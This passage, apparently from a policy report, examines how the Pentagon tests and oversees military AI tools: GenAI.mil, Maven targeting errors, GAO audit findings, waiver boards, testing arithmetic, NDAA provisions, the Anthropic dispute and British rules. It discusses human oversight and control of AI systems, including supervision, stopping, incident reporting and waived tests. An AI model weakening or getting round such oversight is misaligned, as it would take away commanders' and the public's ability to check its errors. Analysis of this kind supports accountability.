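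A simple calculation supports him. If AI halves the share of strikes that are mistakes but lets a force strike twice as many targets, the number of mistakes stays the same. To use invented rates, a mistake rate of 0.5% across 13,000 targets would mean 65 mistaken strikes, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 13. The Pentagon can't know the real mistake rate, or whether Maven has raised or lowered it, without checking what each strike hit.

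Checking strikes afterwards is slow and uncertain, particularly in a country where US investigators can't visit the site. Satellite pictures can show a collapsed roof but not who was under it. Yet journalists and human rights groups established a good deal about Minab from pictures, videos and interviews, so the Pentagon, with its resources, could check at least a random sample of its strikes.

Brennan accepts that AI gave US forces real advantages in Iran, but argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation before a strike. This is more demanding than having a person approve each target. An analyst who sees only a target's name, location and priority has no basis for questioning it. To doubt the entry for Minab, the analyst would have needed the date of the latest picture, earlier pictures to compare it with and enough time to examine them.

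A commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, raises the related problem of when human judgement takes place. If the target is a building on a list, people can assess it carefully days ahead, when delay does little harm. If it is a moving launcher, they may have to exercise their judgement even earlier, by agreeing what kinds of evidence the software must have before it is allowed to recommend a strike. In both cases, a person who first becomes involved in the last few seconds can do little more than consent.

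Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". One such feature would hold back any target not verified within a set period until an analyst checks a new image. If each check took half an hour, 50 analysts could check all of the first day's 1,000 targets in ten hours. Alerts like those CNN's sources described are weaker, because a busy planner can dismiss them. A hold that only a named officer could lift would also leave a record of how often officers chose to strike on old information.

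## Who checks the tools, and what is missing?

Many people can check a military AI tool after the decision to buy it and before an officer acts on its output, but most of them don't check whether its answers are right. Security staff check who can access the data, lawyers review particular strikes, and judges consider disputes brought to court. CDAO is mainly responsible for making sure that someone also tests the answers, but it is short of staff and under orders to move faster.

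### The checks from purchase to use

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) describes how the Pentagon divides the work. CDAO writes policy and guidance. The armed services and agencies, which the Pentagon calls components, carry them out and find their own staff. An official must also accept the security risks of software, by granting an "authorization to operate", before it runs on a military network.

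Autonomous weapons get closer scrutiny. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before anyone uses it in operations. A language model that suggests a route or ranks a list of targets isn't itself a weapon, so this review probably won't cover it, even if a strike depends heavily on its output.

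| Check | What it covers | Office chatbot | Planning tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO policy | Rules for buying and using AI | Yes | Yes |
| Security approval | Access to the data and the system | Yes | Yes |
| Operational testing office | Whether major systems work in realistic conditions | Unlikely | Only as part of a larger program |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | No | Usually not |
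| Commanders and lawyers | A particular order, plan or strike | Rarely | Yes |
| Inspectors general and GAO | Selected programs, usually afterwards | Possible | Possible |
| Congress | Laws, money and required reports | Yes | Yes |
| Courts | A dispute that someone brings | Rarely | Rarely |
| Vendor | The model before release, and any limits in the contract | Yes | Yes, but it may see little of classified use |

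### When an office tool becomes a planning tool

Suppose a logistics sergeant builds an agent on GenAI.mil to format convoy requests. It works well, and a month later a colleague uploads road data and asks it for the best route too. By autumn, three battalions are copying its routes into their orders. Nobody has bought anything new, the data has stayed in the same secure environment, and the agent isn't a weapon, so none of the first four checks in the table has an obvious reason to start again. A commander will still read the order and may catch a bad route, but may not know that the route came from a tool built for formatting.

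Senior leaders can also initiate the change. Agent Network is meant to embed AI agents in command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). A model that did well at office work would need new tests for use in those systems.

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to form a team, led by CDAO, that could close this gap. Under section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy, the team must write a standard method for assessing AI models, match the level of assessment to the risk of the final use, and create a process for approving uses. If the team writes the rules well, the convoy agent would need a new approval when it started choosing routes.

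Basumallik and colleagues point out that the required assessments cover only "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year in the Pentagon. GenAI.mil has more than 3,000 times that many. The convoy agent might have 40, so the law wouldn't require an assessment if the Pentagon counted it as a separate system. If it counted as part of GenAI.mil, a single assessment could cover more than 100,000 agents that do quite different things. It would make more sense to base the threshold on the harm an error could do than on the number of users.

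### What GAO found in October 2026

Responsible AI is the Pentagon's name for its principles and procedures for making AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. The Pentagon adopted the ethical principles it grew out of in February 2020 and issued a plan with 64 tasks in 2022. Officials presented it partly as a way to speed up adoption, because soldiers are more willing to use a tool they trust.

A working council has coordinated this effort since 2021, but CDAO officials acknowledged to GAO that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO linked the gap to competing AI work, including a generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Officials from four components said they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration could have helped with. For example, Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon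 Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan, and that the Air Force found it hard to learn what other components were doing while it built its own oversight structure.

The council was meeting again about four months before GenAI.mil opened, so the gap in its meetings can't explain much about how the Pentagon ran the portal. But the council still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

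CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. One of the ten was for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by then, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. Three people working on nothing else all year could spend about 16 hours on each use, and ten people could spend about 55. The components do most of the reviewing, but three people still can't easily write guidance for them, answer their questions and notice which ones have fallen behind.

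CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 tasks as unfinished in April 2026, about four years after the plan came out. This count is a crude measure because it weights minor and major tasks equally.

GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI use each:

| Question about the selected use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
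| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three didn't know |
| Has the component set up an oversight body in its guidance, or started to? | Nine yes |

GAO cautioned that these results can't show how common the problems are across the Pentagon. The sample wasn't random, and even in a random sample of ten, four "none" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The components answered between June and August 2025, before GenAI.mil existed, although GAO updated its case summaries through March 2026. The survey does show that some offices described an AI project to auditors without having identified its operational risks.

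Two of the comments matter more for commercial models. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment, where the Pentagon is now adding models from several companies. The Air Force reported that it could see too little of the data and algorithms behind vendors' proprietary models. A component can still test such a model by giving it tasks and grading the answers, but will find it harder to work out why the model failed.

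GAO recommended that CDAO write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email, but neither has a completion date, and GAO has no power to enforce them. An earlier GAO report asked the Pentagon for a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, after finding that nobody was responsible for finishing that work. GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce and on collaboration were still open in May 2026, so GAO has suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry them out.

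### An office that both promotes and checks AI

CDAO's position in the Pentagon is part of the difficulty. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that two documents defining CDAO's role and AI policy were still drafts in June 2024, which left other offices unsure what it was responsible for. The Pentagon has since issued a directive that gives CDAO the main policy oversight of AI.

Then, in August 2025, the Pentagon moved CDAO down a level, from reporting to the deputy secretary of defense to reporting to Emil Michael, an under secretary. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led CDAO's predecessor, said such a move signals to the force that "This isn't a priority", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. Supporters replied that the move would help the Pentagon make a uniform push for AI. The spread of GenAI.mil suggests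 they were right about adoption.

CDAO runs GenAI.mil, measures its success and writes the rules for its safe use, and Michael is one of the portal's main advocates. Keeping these jobs close together makes some sense, because the people who run a tool know it best and outsiders may ask for tests that make no sense. But an office that has promised rapid adoption has little incentive to publish a high error rate, so someone outside that chain of command should at least choose the test questions and see the results.

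The Pentagon also doesn't systematically record what it learns from buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, including four by the Pentagon, and found that none of the agencies did this because their policies didn't require it. One Pentagon component may therefore negotiate a useful clause on testing while another signs a contract without one. The Pentagon agreed in April to change its policy.

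Outsiders would find it hard to collect those lessons themselves. Most federal agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses, but the Pentagon doesn't. GAO's auditors chose their Pentagon cases from a classified list of more than 200 activities.

### What the January memo changed

Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January 2026 listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. He told Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The board can't waive an assessment that Congress has ordered, but it can waive the many Pentagon testing rules that are only department policy.

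Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy secretary waive its reviews of autonomous weapons for an urgent military need. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to report any such waiver to Congress within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason, the system and the expected duration. The section doesn't cover waived tests for planning tools, so Congress might never hear about them. Extending the notice requirement to AI tools that plan operations or suggest targets would take very little work and wouldn't delay any deployment.

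In the memo, the Department of War also made the ability to deploy new models within 30 days of their release a primary criterion for buying them. By early July, contracts for AI services were to include standard "any lawful use" language, which stops a vendor from forbidding uses that the law allows. The law prohibits some terrible uses but sets very few requirements for accuracy. For example, it probably doesn't prohibit planning a convoy with a model that gets one travel time in ten wrong, though doing so would be foolish.

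These rules rest on Hegseth's judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he gave no estimate of either risk. Alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers and users intend.

### Is delay really the bigger risk?

There is a serious case for fielding new models quickly. Older models often make more mistakes, so keeping one in service while testers examine its successor can do harm too. Opponents are adopting the same technology. Even a long trial in a test center would miss some faults, because they appear only when thousands of people use a tool for real work.

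The cost of a delay, however, is only the difference between the new model and the one already in use. An office that waits two months for the next version of Gemini still has the current version. The benefit of waiting depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the new model would save a headquarters b hours a month more than the old one. A test delays it by t months, takes k hours of work, and has a probability p of preventing a failure that would cost L hours. The test is worthwhile if

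p × L > t × b + k

With a saving of 200 hours a month, a one-month delay, 100 hours of testing and a 10% chance of preventing a failure, the test is worthwhile if the failure would waste more than 3,000 hours. A bad template for leave requests is unlikely to waste that much time. A planning tool that uses outdated bridge ratings could easily waste more, and could also get people killed, which no number of saved hours can offset.

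So Hegseth's judgement is reasonable for much of the work on GenAI.mil but hard to defend as a general rule. The argument about learning from real use has a similar limit. Users quickly notice a badly formatted memo, but a false figure in a report to Congress may go unnoticed for years, and a mistake in a strike may be discovered only after the missile has landed.

A faster rollout helps against an opponent only if the tool improves the force, and the Pentagon can't tell whether it does without a test. Congress asked for a more balanced judgement in section 1513 of the 2026 act, which tells the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing down AI against the security risks when it writes security rules for contractors. Basumallik and colleagues see a clear contrast between this provision and the memo.

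### What can testers do in 30 days?

Testers could give a model 500 real staff tasks with known answers. The model can finish them in hours, and if experts spent 12 minutes grading each answer, the grading would take 100 hours, or half a week for five people. If 3% of the answers were wrong, the testers could say with reasonable confidence that the true error rate on such tasks was between about 2% and 5%. They could reuse most of the tasks for the next model if they kept them secret so that no company could train on them.

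Rare but serious errors need far more tests. If r is the true rate of serious errors, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. For that chance to fall to 5%, the number of tests has to be roughly

n ≈ 3 / r

To show that a model makes a serious error less than once in 1,000 tasks, testers would therefore need about 3,000 tasks with no serious errors. Grading them would take 600 hours, which four people could just about manage in a month. To show a rate below one in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 such tasks, and nearly 40 graders to finish in the same time. The Pentagon could afford the graders, but writing that many realistic planning problems would take much longer than a month.

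| Question | Can testers answer it in 30 days? |
|---|---|
| How often does the model get routine staff tasks wrong? | Yes |
| Does it give the same advice when someone rewords the question? | Yes |
| Does it make fewer than one serious error in 1,000 tasks? | Just about |
| Do users notice its mistakes? | Partly, in a short trial with planted errors |
| Does it still work when connected to live military data? | Partly, if the connection already exists |
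| Do users become careless or lose skills after months of use? | No |
| Does a unit with the tool perform better in the field? | Rarely, because it takes an exercise |

Security preparation may take longer than all of this. ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil nearly seven months after it was announced for the platform, and testers could have worked on accuracy during that time without delaying the release.

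A sensible compromise would be to let new models into the portal after a month of basic tests, but keep planning and targeting software on an older version that has been tested for longer. If the longer tests took four months, planners would use a model that was a few months old. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon can't work with models that are "months or years old", but for targeting, a model with a known error rate is probably better than a slightly more capable one whose error rate is unknown.

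### Fewer people to test

The Pentagon's most independent tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees tests of major systems under realistic conditions and reports to both the secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from about 94 staff to 46, arguing that it duplicated the services' own work. Some of it may have, but the main reason for having an outside tester is that the services want their own programs to succeed.

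The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee nevertheless proposed that the office also make sure autonomous and AI systems work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Planning tools should be tested this way, but the office could run few such tests with a third of its funding.

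In early 2025 the Pentagon also moved to close or shrink the offices that helped commanders prevent and investigate civilian deaths. Specialists in those offices were responsible for checking whether buildings on target lists still had a military use, and for passing on what went wrong in earlier strikes. Software can flag an old photograph, but a person still has to follow up on it. Nobody has shown that these cuts contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

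Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that GAO found the Pentagon had no plan to review the effects of reducing its civilian workforce, although the law requires an analysis before such cuts. The Pentagon replied that it was evaluating the findings. Without a review of those effects, it is hard to say how the wider staff cuts have affected checking.

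### What Congress has required

Congress has the strongest powers of any outside body, since it can forbid a use, pay for testing and demand reports. So far it has mostly told the Pentagon to design its own safeguards, with generous deadlines:

| Requirement in the 2026 act | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Committee on the future of AI, including risks from advanced systems | 1 April 2026 |
| Team to assess AI models | 1 June 2026 |
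| The committee's report to Congress | 31 January 2027 |
| Standard method for assessing models | 1 June 2027 |
| Assessments of all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

GenAI.mil will have been open for more than two years by the last deadline. At the pace Hegseth ordered, the Pentagon could have replaced the models on it many times by then. An assessment will therefore be useful only if the team can repeat it quickly for each new model. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that the committee existed, although the Pentagon didn't have to announce it.

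The proposals for fiscal 2027 were more specific. The Senate committee's June draft would require that people be able to supervise, stop and manually control autonomous and AI systems, and that the systems record how they select targets. It would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from nuclear targeting. It would also write the current review of autonomous weapons into law, so Hegseth's waiver board could not waive it.

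Both chambers considered a way to record failures. The Senate committee proposed a repository of malfunctions, unintended behavior and near misses, and the House Armed Services Committee proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. This may be the most useful idea in either draft. Aviation became safer partly because crews report near misses. With a similar record, the military might discover that 30 offices had received the same false regulation number. Errors that nobody notices would still go unreported, so the record can't replace testing.

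The House proposals also included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and an update of the policy on autonomous systems. Speed and safety don't have to conflict, because under such a framework the military could put a new model into service quickly if it had passed a standard set of tests.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the 2027 act. The House released a version the same day, but differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on the operational testing office's leadership and annual reports, a shared repository for test data, and a pilot program to protect the data that AI systems use. In *Congress is putting Iran war and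 counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*, Myers (2026) describes the draft more broadly as an attempt to rein in Hegseth.

Even a strict law depends on the information that reaches Congress. Fortune (2026) notes that the Pentagon has never passed an audit, and Michael says AI now drafts some of its required reports. Congress could ask the Pentagon to label those reports and state who checked the facts. Committee staff would then know which ones to examine first.

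### The vendor, the courts and the Anthropic dispute

Vendors can also check their tools, by testing models before release and by prohibiting some uses. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The dispute became public in February 2026, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security systems.

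In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the rulings concerned different laws, so one did not overturn the other. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

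The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that the government, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and a commander shouldn't discover during an operation that a supplier objects to it. But a developer may know that its model isn't reliable enough for a particular use, and the law may not yet cover that use. Anthropic's limits would have been a weak safeguard for everyone else because they applied to only one company's model, and the Pentagon replaced that model in Maven within months.

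The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Other vendors that update their models may have some of the same ability. A rule that brings in new versions every month makes the Pentagon more dependent on that ability. Testing each update before it reaches a sensitive system would reduce the risk, whichever company supplied the update.

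Neither court had to decide how often Claude was wrong or whether staff relied on it too much. Courts may eventually hear such questions, for example if a contractor sues over a faulty decision, but secrecy and the rules on who may sue keep most military operations out of court. Once "any lawful use" terms remove the vendor's limits, the Pentagon has to do nearly all the work of deciding whether a model suits a task.

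### How Britain assigns responsibility

Britain's Ministry of Defence has tried to make specific people answerable for AI. In 2024 it issued Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), a set of rules for dependable AI. Each of 17 organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, has since named a senior officer for responsible AI. Each officer submits a yearly statement on how their organisation follows the rules, with evidence that auditors can check, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

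Staff handle most risks at the lowest suitable level, but uses that are new, contentious or especially risky may need approval from very senior officials or even a minister. This could help with the convoy agent, because approval depends on the risk of the use rather than the tool's original purpose. Somebody would still have to notice that the agent had started choosing routes. The ministry says that having working-level officers inside individual units is a successful model for reporting incidents and passing on guidance. These officers are also the most likely to hear about such a change.

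There is little evidence that the British rules work better than the American ones, although they look better on paper. The senior officers don't test or certify any system, and the published report summarises their statements but gives no error rates and describes no failed projects. The ministry was assessing itself when it concluded that the level of oversight matched the level of AI activity. GAO's findings look worse partly because GAO is an outside auditor and counted the empty posts and unfinished tasks.

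Britain has the same shortage. In their statements, all of the officers identified finding enough qualified people as the biggest challenge, and the ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage". Without a tester, the named officer who signs a statement can't find out how often the model is wrong.
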